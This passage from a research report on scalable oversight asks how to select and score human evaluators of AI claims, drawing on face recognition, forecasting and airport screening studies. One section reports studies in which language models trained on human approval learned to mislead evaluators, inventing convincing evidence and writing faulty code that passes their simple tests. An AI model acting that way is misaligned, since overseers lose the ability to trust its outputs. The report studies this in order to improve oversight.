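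The experts succeeded because they knew the strong cues in AI text. They recognised words that AI systems overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and formulaic sentences. One noticed the invented names, as 63 percent of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. The non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than AI systems. Yet they rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with the experts' 4.4, so an organisation that chose people by confidence would have had trouble telling the groups apart.

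The study used AI systems from 2024, and newer ones may leave fewer traces. It measured whether people could tell who wrote an article, not whether they could tell if it was true.

### Selecting people who are good with faces

Face recognition is one of the best-documented cases of selection by test. "Super-recognisers", the top 2 or 3 percent of the population, are unusually good at remembering faces or telling whether two photographs show the same person. Dunn, Summersby and colleagues (2020), in *UNSW Face Test*, gave 80 students the same difficult test twice, a week apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.59. They cite 0.70 for the widely used Cambridge Face Memory Test. At a correlation of 0.59, top scorers should lose about two-fifths of their lead over the average on a retest, so they recommend a strict cutoff followed by further tests.

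In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) followed this approach in an Australian police force. They gave 1,600 officers three tests and invited those whose average score was at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm. The 38 who took part completed ten more tests many weeks later and were about 20 percent more accurate than students. On some tasks they matched or beat forensic examiners, whose job is to compare faces.

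Individual results varied, but stricter selection helped. Eleven of the 38 had passed the cutoff on each of the three screening tests, not just on average. When asked to find a person among similar faces chosen by facial recognition software, these 11 were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the whole group.

Smaller studies found similar advantages. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97 percent on a hard matching task, compared with 90 percent for forensic examiners and 82 percent for students. In *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, the London officers averaged 96 percent on a standard test, compared with 81 percent for police trainees. A high score on a single test is less dependable evidence of skill. *EGEFACE* cites evidence that many people with top scores on the Cambridge face memory test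 did no better than ordinary people when they had to remember faces for longer.

### Can super-recognisers spot AI-generated faces?

The screening tests used real faces, so testing people on AI-generated faces shows whether the skill extends to a task closer to AI oversight. In Dunn, White and colleagues' *Too good to be true*, 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15 percent and 89 motivated volunteers by 7 percent. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that people with average face recognition did only slightly better than chance.

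Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from a newer generator and found worse performance. Shown one face at a time, super-recognisers identified 41 percent of the fakes and ordinary participants about 30 percent. After allowing for how often each group mistook real faces for fakes, the super-recognisers were at chance (a d′ of 0.02). Ordinary participants were well below chance, at about −0.5, because the generated faces looked more real to them than the real ones.

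Selection therefore gave a clear advantage over other people but not useful accuracy. In a second experiment, participants saw a real and a generated face side by side. Super-recognisers picked out the fake 54 percent of the time and ordinary participants 42 percent. An organisation that knew this could reverse the ordinary participants' answers and be right 58 percent of the time, better than the super-recognisers. It could learn this only by testing people on faces whose origin it already knew.

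Training took about five minutes. The researchers pointed out typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then gave feedback on ten practice faces. Among new participants who received this training, super-recognisers identified 64 percent of fakes in the one-face task and ordinary participants identified 51 percent. Sensitivity improved by about the same amount in both groups, so selecting super-recognisers still helped after training. Trained super-recognisers were the only group that performed reliably above chance.

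Skill at spotting AI-generated faces may not extend to other AI-generated material. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people judged 40 faces and 40 voices. They were right about 65 percent of the faces and 54 percent of the voices, and sensitivity (d′) on one task explained only 2 percent of the variation in sensitivity on the other (p = 0.053). But the voice scores may have been too noisy to reveal a link. With 40 voices per person, chance alone would give d′ a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the observed standard deviation was 0.45.

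### Cues, feedback and room above chance

People can differ in skill even when their average accuracy is low. The students who took the UNSW Face Test twice averaged only 60 percent in the first week, but their retest correlation implies lasting differences with a standard deviation of about 4 points, at least four times the estimate for lie detection. This weakens but doesn't rule out the explanation that lie-catchers look so alike because they perform too close to chance for differences to show.

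Feedback is another possible explanation, since forecasters saw their scores, while people who believe a lie may never find out. Gray and colleagues' participants improved after a few corrections, although they also learned what flaws to look for. However, feedback does not seem necessary for lasting differences. The experts on AI-written articles received none during the study, though their work had given them plenty of text they knew to be AI-written, and face recognition ability appears to be largely inherited. Feedback also cannot help much when there is little to learn. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* concludes that teaching people the right cues would improve lie detection less than making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently.

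The strength of the cues, and how unevenly people can use them, fits the evidence best. The explanations make different predictions about evaluators who judge fluent but false AI claims:

- If cues matter most, evaluators should differ when a false claim contains a flaw that some of them can find, such as a faulty calculation or a quotation that doesn't support the conclusion. They should be nearly equal, and poor, when they have only the tone of the answer to go on, because an AI system can state a falsehood as smoothly as a truth.
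- If feedback matters most, evaluators who learn the right answers should pull ahead of those who don't, and years of unscored experience should add little.
- If the main problem is a lack of room above chance, differences should appear once the claims are easier, even if the evaluators have no new evidence.

If the first of these accounts is right, an organisation may gain more from improving the evidence than from searching for gifted evaluators. It could require the AI system to cite sources or show its working, or have a second system look for mistakes, as in debate. Better evidence could also make selection more worthwhile by giving skilled evaluators something to use. But if the evidence makes errors obvious to everyone, as the information about incentives did for lie-catchers, there would be no need to select evaluators.

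## Does a good record carry over to new subjects and stronger AI systems?

An organisation can score evaluators only on claims whose truth it already knows, but it needs them to judge claims that nobody has checked. Those claims may be harder than the test questions and may come from a newer AI system. A track record is therefore useful only if skill carries over to these new claims, which researchers call transfer.

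An evaluator's new work can differ from the test in its subject, its difficulty or the AI system being evaluated. Forecasting provides the best evidence about changes of subject. For stronger AI systems, experiments show how evaluators' average accuracy falls, but not whether the same evaluators remain more accurate than the others.

### Superforecasters on new subjects

Superforecasters earned that title mainly by forecasting geopolitical questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), some qualified through Good Judgment Open, a continuous online tournament also about geopolitics.

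Superforecasters faced different subjects in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known.

Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

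People with records in geopolitics matched specialists on the specialists' own subjects, but this may not show that their skill carried over. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, so someone who generally expects little change would have done well on them without understanding the subject.

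AI progress was much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
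| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four questions are treated as yes/no questions, the superforecasters' probabilities average a base-2 logarithmic score of −3.7 and the experts' average −2.2. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored −1. However, a single mistaken view about the pace of AI could produce all four misses, so they are weaker evidence than misses on four unrelated questions would be.

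The superforecasters came closer on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. In both fields, superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This made them more accurate than the experts when a technology progressed slowly but less accurate when it progressed quickly, so their overall record may depend partly on how fast the subjects in the test were changing.

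Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap.

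By then, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. Their median date for AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. For AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, the superforecasters' date was 2028 and the experts' was 2030.

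Both groups may still have been too cautious. They expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. The evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

Superforecasters' habit of updating their forecasts helped them in the original tournament, and it seems to have carried over to AI better than the accuracy of their first guesses did. But they may have just moved towards the experts' published views, and an evaluator who has to judge a claim today has no opportunity to do that.

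### From easy questions to hard ones

The tournament's organisers also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100, and none was statistically significant. They had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose estimates of distant risks to trust.

Good forecasters may still be skilled at long range. If the true risk lies near the middle of the estimates, accurate people could cluster around it, and the correlation would be zero even if their skill transferred perfectly. A more informative test would be whether the accurate forecasters' estimates of distant risks are closer together than other people's. For now, short-term records give little reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial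 general intelligence exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

Harder questions can leave almost no benefit from selecting evaluators, even if the evaluators' ranking doesn't change. Suppose two evaluators have abilities of 0 and 1 in the item response model that allows for guessing, and they answer two-option questions with a discrimination of 1. They would be right 75 and 87 percent of the time on a question with a difficulty of 0, but only 51 and 52 percent of the time on a question with a difficulty of 4.

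### Models trained to win approval

Misleading answers can make evaluators do worse than guessing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged language models' answers before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In one task, a small model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

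The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from human verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from the preferences of people comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, if at all, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

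| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Screening evaluators on a short record did not prevent a high error rate in a study by Wen and colleagues. The researchers began with 45 readers and 20 programmers, gave each of them ten practice items, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Evaluators who passed the screening still had an error rate of 59 percent, which is worse than chance.

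The methods people used to check the trained models failed. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Evaluators relied more on their own tests because the programming model's code was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious flaws they looked for first. One incorrect program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, but only 27 percent of the benchmark's full set. An evaluator with an excellent record of finding obvious flaws could lose that advantage once a model stops producing them.

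In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged the experiment. They found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so these models could reward an argument only for sounding right. They also found that the model being trained received passages cut so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable. When they fixed these problems in the version based on chatbot preferences and switched to a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not rerun the other versions or repeat the tests with human evaluators.

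The original researchers replied in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans'*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that cutting long texts short is common in training, and that withholding the passage imitated real evaluators who have no time to check a long source.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models. But it matters less for evaluators' track records, because real people judged the answers and made more mistakes after the models had learned to sound right. An organisation whose training has the same effect, for whatever reason, should expect its evaluators' past scores to overstate their accuracy.

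Other studies also suggest this, though they did not measure people's errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised satisfaction ratings and also increased empty rhetoric and unverified claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code, in which overseers succeeded less often as the system they were checking grew stronger.

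### AI persuaders and human ones

Evaluators who earned their records against human debaters may have faced easier opponents than AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the first study, people rated a UK policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again.

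Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them reduced its lead but didn't eliminate it. None of 275 individual persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In a later study, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

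The listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. AI's advantage was only slightly smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

These people were survey participants giving their opinions, and nobody had asked them to check facts or paid them to be right. They also heard only one side, as in consultancy. In a debate, an opponent is there to point out false claims, so the results don't show that trained judges would do equally badly. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but that would not help a judge who has to give a verdict at the end of the conversation.

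AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Word limits might help an evaluator's record with human debaters carry over to AI ones. Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters to stay within 100 words per turn, nearly twice the length that removed AI's advantage.

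### Do the same evaluators stay ahead?

Old track records can still be useful when average accuracy falls. If every evaluator becomes 15 points less accurate, their ranking stays the same. But no published study seems to have ranked evaluators by how well they judge whether AI claims are correct, then checked whether the ranking held on another subject or against a stronger system.

Wen and colleagues came close to testing this, because the same people judged answers from before and after training. They report that error rates rose for 71 percent of evaluators in the first version of the reading task, 76 percent in the second and 90 percent in the programming task. The remaining evaluators may have been lucky rather than resistant. If one person judged each answer, each reader saw only about seven answers from each model. Even if training had raised everyone's true error rate by the same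 16 points in the first version, about 37 percent of readers would have looked no worse by chance, which is more than the 29 percent who did. The figures therefore give no sign of a resistant group, though a small one could have gone undetected. The researchers note that they did not study evaluators of differing ability.

Rankings can also change just because an AI system is wrong more often. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream views were more likely than sceptics to give way when an adviser contradicted them. If the adviser were right in 90 percent of these disagreements and judges gave way at the rates observed, mainstream judges would end up right 74 percent of the time and sceptics 71 percent. If the adviser were right in only 40 percent, mainstream judges would end up right 55 percent of the time and sceptics 65 percent. The observed rates are uncertain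 because the samples were small, but they show how the evaluators who lead on a test with a reliable AI system could fall behind with an unreliable one.

The closest direct test measured whether people could tell if a human or an AI wrote an article, which is a different task from judging whether the article is correct. When Russell and colleagues switched their five experts from articles by GPT-4o to articles by other AI systems, four still did far better than chance, but one fell to about chance. An organisation relying on the earlier scores would not have foreseen this drop, and the group's average confidence on the first set of o1-pro articles was still 4.2 out of 5.

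The order of the other experts also changed. The expert who scored highest on GPT-4o's articles came last on Claude's, having relied heavily on spotting words that AI systems overuse but not knowing which ones Claude favoured. But the original order was weak evidence of who was better, since all five experts were within five correct answers of each other on the first 60 articles.

### Is judging arguments a general skill?

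Irving and Askell hoped in 2019 that skill at judging arguments would transfer. This hope has some basis, since much of a judge's work looks the same in every subject. A judge has to notice when a quotation doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it, when one side hasn't answered an objection, or when a debater offers confidence instead of evidence. Debate is also meant to bring the relevant facts into the transcript, so that the judge needs less outside knowledge. Forecasting research offers some support, because people who forecast well for one region tended to do well for others, and superforecasters matched experts on questions outside geopolitics.

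A good record may not carry over to new subjects because people often need knowledge of the subject to see what is wrong with an argument. A reader can check whether a quotation supports a claim about a story, but may not know that a medical argument has left out the usual treatment. Skill at detection can also depend on familiarity with particular cues, as it did for the expert who relied on AI vocabulary. And a system trained to win approval can learn to exploit general habits of judgement. If careful evaluators trust consistent arguments with plenty of evidence, training can produce false arguments that have both qualities.

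Carro and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, in which people read a debate about one claim and then judged a related claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = 1.0). A clear gain would have shown that people could apply what they had learned about the topic, but not that good judges of one topic are good judges of another.

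General skill probably matters most when evaluators have all the information they need to reach the right answer. A good record should therefore carry over better from one story to another, or between legal documents that come with their sources, than from stories to medicine. There is less reason to expect it to carry over to an AI system trained against the habits that made an evaluator successful. The evidence is too limited to quantify transfer across either subjects or AI systems.

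### An experiment to measure transfer

Researchers could test whether a good record carries over by giving about 80 evaluators three sets of 100 AI claims, with half the claims in each set false. Sets A and B would cover the same subject at the same difficulty and use the same AI system. Set C would differ in subject, difficulty, or AI system, but only one of the three. Everyone would judge all three sets in random order and learn the answers only at the end, so that gains from practice or feedback aren't mistaken for skill that carries over.

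The correlation between scores on A and B shows how well the ranking holds when nothing important changes. The correlation between A and C will be lower if the change disrupts it. Luck weakens both correlations, but the researchers can correct for this:

transfer = r_AC / √(reliability of A × reliability of C)

Here r_AC is the correlation between scores on A and C. The correlation between A and B gives the reliability of A, and comparing two halves of C, adjusted for their shorter length, gives the reliability of C. A result of 1 means the lasting differences between evaluators are the same on both sets, and 0 means they are unrelated.

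Suppose evaluators are right 80 percent of the time on average and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, about the spread implied by the NYU model for human debates. Scores on A and B should then have a correlation of about 0.61. If the correlation between A and C is 0.30 and C is equally reliable, transfer is about 0.5. The top fifth of evaluators on A would beat the average by about 5.5 points on B but only 2.7 points on C. An organisation could use the 2.7-point gain to decide whether selection is worthwhile.

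The researchers would need separate versions of C for a new subject, harder questions and a different AI system. To test the effect of a more persuasive system, they should have it argue for assigned answers, half of them wrong. Otherwise evaluators might do better simply because the new system is right more often. They should avoid screening out weak evaluators, because correlations shrink when the evaluators have similar ability.

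At 11 minutes per claim and $16 an hour, one version of the experiment would cost about $70,000 for all 80 evaluators.

An organisation could keep one record for each evaluator if performance transferred strongly between subjects, but would otherwise need a separate record for each subject. If evaluators' rankings changed with the AI system, the organisation would have to retest them whenever it adopted a new model. The experiment can't measure transfer to questions that nobody can answer. Researchers could get indirect evidence by using questions that specialists can answer but the evaluators can't, and checking whether transfer weakens as the gap in knowledge grows.

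## How many checked answers does it take to identify a good evaluator?

An experiment on transfer can average over many evaluators, so luck in any one person's score has little effect on the result. An organisation deciding whom to hire, however, has to rely on individual scores. The number of checked answers it needs depends mainly on how much its evaluators differ in actual skill, which it usually does not know at the start.

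### How much of a score is luck?

Classical test theory, the standard model in psychological testing, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error due to chance. The true score is what a person would average on an endless test. If the errors average zero and have no connection with the true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from true differences:

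reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

As in the lie detection studies, the error variance for n right-or-wrong verdicts with an average accuracy of p is about p(1 − p)/n.

Suppose evaluators are right 75 percent of the time on average, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The true variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. If each evaluator judges 20 checked claims, the error variance is 0.75 × 0.25 / 20 ≈ 0.0094, so

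reliability = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0094) ≈ 0.21

The organisation now keeps the top tenth of evaluators. If scores follow a bell curve, this group averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of observed scores is about 10.9 points, so the group scores about 19 points above the mean, or about 94 percent. Only 21 percent of that lead reflects real differences in accuracy, so the group's true accuracy is about 79 percent. The table repeats the calculation for longer tests.

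| Checked claims per evaluator | Reliability | Apparent accuracy of top tenth | True accuracy of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 94% | 79% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 89% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 87% | 82% |
| 300 | 0.80 | 85% | 83% |

Knowing everyone's true accuracy exactly would raise the last figure only to 84 percent. The gain from selection grows with the square root of reliability, so 20 claims are enough to get nearly half of the possible gain, and going from 100 to 300 claims adds about one percentage point.

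A short record is much less adequate for a decision about one person. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, a 2025 study of airport security officers by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, cites a minimum reliability of 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 when the score has consequences for the person. In this example, reaching 0.7 requires 175 claims and reaching 0.8 requires 300.

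The number of checked claims needed depends heavily on how much evaluators differ in true accuracy. If the standard deviation of true accuracy is 10 points, 75 claims are enough for a reliability of 0.8. If the standard deviation is 1 point, which is more than the main estimate for lie detection, the same reliability takes 7,500 claims. With that smaller spread, choosing the top tenth of evaluators after 100 claims would improve accuracy by only 0.4 points.

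An organisation can estimate the true variance by subtracting p(1 − p)/n from the observed variance, but a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. With 20 evaluators and 20 claims each, the standard error is about 0.004, larger than the true variance of 0.0025 in the example. With 80 evaluators and 100 claims each, it falls to about 0.0007.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

Shrinkage means correcting each score for the luck it probably contains:

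estimated accuracy = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose one evaluator got 19 of 20 claims right and another got 88 of 100. The raw scores, 95 and 88 percent, favour the first. After shrinkage, the estimates are 79 percent for the first and 82 percent for the second, because shrinkage lowers a score more when it rests on fewer answers. Even so, the second evaluator has only about a 72 percent chance of being the better one.

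If everyone has judged the same number of claims, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. The organisation can still use the shrunken scores to estimate how well the people it picks will perform and decide whether the expected gain justifies dropping the others.

The formula should use the average of the evaluator's own group. If experienced staff are right 85 percent of the time and new recruits 70 percent, pulling everyone's estimate towards a common average would underrate the staff and overrate the recruits.

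### When there are few errors to catch

Only false claims test how well someone catches errors. If evaluators catch 75 percent of false claims on average, with a true standard deviation of 5 percentage points between evaluators, then measuring that ability with a reliability of 0.8 takes 300 false claims per person. If 2 percent of an AI system's claims are false, an evaluator would have to judge 15,000 claims to see 300 false ones. At 11 minutes per claim, the length of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, this would take 2,750 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

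Some systems make errors more often. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5 percent of responses from a medical AI system called AMIE. Even at that rate, collecting 300 errors would take about 4,600 responses, and somebody would have to find the errors first, which is the main reason for planting errors instead.

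### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have had this problem for decades, because real bombs almost never turn up in luggage. They use threat image projection, in which software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn immediately whether it was a fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that many countries require the practice, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats.

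Buser and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, with about 1.2 million fake threats and 728 screeners. They randomly split each person's results into two halves and measured how well the scores agreed. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

The formula matched the observed reliabilities closely. On average, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 125 fake threats per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. If the average hit rate was about 85 percent, these numbers imply that screeners' true hit rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points, the same as in the example above.

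The number of images needed rose with the screeners' average hit rate. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth, because the higher hit rate left less room for screeners to differ. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had just seen the same images too often. They recommend replacing easy images when the hit rate approaches 90 percent.

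In an earlier study, screeners' scores were more reliable when the test images were harder. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared 333 screeners of cabin bags with 74 screeners of checked luggage. The cabin images were so easy that scores from odd and even days had a correlation of only 0.33 after seven months. For checked luggage, where the images were harder, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

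The two also differed in how the software presented threats. For checked luggage, it showed complete images of prepared bags, but for cabin bags it placed the threat at random among a passenger's belongings, which made some threats much harder to see than others. The odd-even comparison also hides changes over time. For checked luggage, scores from the first eight months correlated at 0.75 with scores from the next eight, a more relevant figure for an organisation that uses old records.

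Screeners who found more of the fake threats were also better at finding real objects. In 1,184 covert tests at the cabin checkpoints that Buser and colleagues studied, people tried to carry prohibited items through, and screeners found 79 percent of the items. A screener whose hit rate on fake threats was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding an item than an average screener, which means finding about 85 percent. Screeners' hit rate was lower in the covert tests than on the fakes, so the fakes were more useful for ranking screeners than for predicting how many real threats they would miss.

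Hit rates also reward people who flag readily. Hofer and Schwaninger found that screeners reported a threat in anywhere from 0 to 19 percent of cabin bags that contained no fake threat. Not all of these reports were false alarms, because they included real prohibited items that screeners had found.

The airport's numbers do not apply directly to AI oversight. It inserted fakes into 2.9 percent of images, so a screener saw 214 fakes in about 7,400 bags, roughly four months' work. An evaluator who needs 11 minutes per claim would take about 1,350 hours to judge 7,400 claims. An organisation could plant errors more often, but the test would then be less like ordinary work.

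### Planting errors in AI output

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to 20 percent for the inexperienced radiologists and 46 percent for the very experienced ones.

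Twelve planted errors were enough to show a large difference between groups, but they would be too few to rank individuals. On 12 cases, the score of a reader with a true accuracy of 46 percent would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

Whoever plants an error knows where it is, so no expert has to find it. But planted errors may be unlike natural ones. The best evidence on this comes from tests of AI systems that review scientific papers, not from tests of people:

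- *Beyond Imitation* (2026) asked people to rate 50 contradictions that an AI system had written into papers. They found that 34 percent did not fit with the neighbouring sentences, which could give the error away to someone who hadn't understood the argument.
- *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied how subtle the errors were. Most reviewers found more of the blatant ones, and the strongest systems still found 57 to 73 percent of the subtlest. The person who writes the errors therefore largely decides how good the reviewers look.
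- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made up only of inserted mistakes would have missed this weakness.

The text around a planted error may contain real mistakes too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and that researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. If an organisation counts every flag on unplanted text as a false alarm, it will penalise evaluators who find such mistakes, much as the airport's software penalised screeners who found real knives. It can avoid this by having someone check at least a sample of the apparent false alarms.

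### Benchmarks and wrong answer keys

Benchmarks, which are sets of questions with published or privately held answers, seem to be the cheapest source of ground truth. An AI system answers the questions, evaluators judge its answers, and the answer key shows which evaluators were right. But the keys contain many mistakes, even when experts wrote them.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June update addressed errors in 42 percent of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

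The same problem occurs beyond mathematics at this level. *SALUS* (2026) audits benchmarks for turning plain questions into database queries. It estimates that about 37 percent of tasks in a November 2025 version of one benchmark, BIRD, contain annotation errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and found that corrections changed AI systems' scores by 7 to 10 points. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) abandoned three datasets for debate experiments with AI judges because the answers were too poor.

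Wrong keys make it harder to tell evaluators apart. If the key is wrong for a random share e of true-or-false claims, an evaluator with a true accuracy of a will score

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Every difference between evaluators shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10 percent of the key wrong, a true standard deviation of 5 points becomes 4, and a reliability of 0.8 takes about 525 claims instead of 300. With 37 percent wrong, it would take about 5,800. (An error in a benchmark problem doesn't always reverse the verdict on an answer, so the damage may be smaller in practice.)

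Errors in the answer key lower the measured accuracy of the best evaluators most. If 10 percent of the key is wrong, someone who is right 95 percent of the time is marked wrong on 14 claims in 100, but is actually right on 9.5 of those 14. For someone who is right 75 percent of the time, only a quarter of the apparent mistakes come from errors in the key. AI systems are affected in the same way. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, and found that for each of the five most accurate models, 42 to 48 percent of the counted errors were on images whose labels an audit had flagged as wrong.

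Random mistakes in the answer key also do less harm than mistakes that evaluators share. If the key contains a plausible falsehood that most evaluators believe, they will be marked correct for repeating it, and anyone who recognises it as false will be marked wrong.

An organisation can look for errors in its answer key by rechecking the claims on which its strongest evaluators disagree with the key. It should also recheck some claims on which they agree, because otherwise every correction will favour those evaluators. AI systems can help find errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained AI critics that identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, so someone still had to check their findings.

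Estimating how many answers in an answer key are wrong takes far less work than correcting them. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) estimated an error rate of 8 percent to within two points by checking about 1,400 of 30,908 image labels. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven people took about two years to review the labels of a large collection of scanned documents. An automated method had found at most 23 percent of the wrong labels, because it learned the original labellers' consistent mistakes and treated them as correct.

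### Experts, later events and proofs

If no answer key exists, a panel of experts can write one, but its contents depend on the standard they apply. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by three commercial AI products. The share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28 to 97 percent when only the review standard changed. An evaluator who ignores small omissions would have a good record under the lenient standard but a poor one under the strict standard. The organisation therefore has to set the standard and explain it to evaluators before it scores them.

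Some claims need no panel because later events settle them, such as a prediction about an experiment or a promise that a piece of software will run without crashing. The answers cannot leak beforehand because they do not exist yet. But by the time an evaluator has 100 resolved claims, the organisation may have replaced the AI system that made them. Records built this way are also skewed toward claims about the near future, and are weak evidence of whether someone can follow a proof or check a citation.

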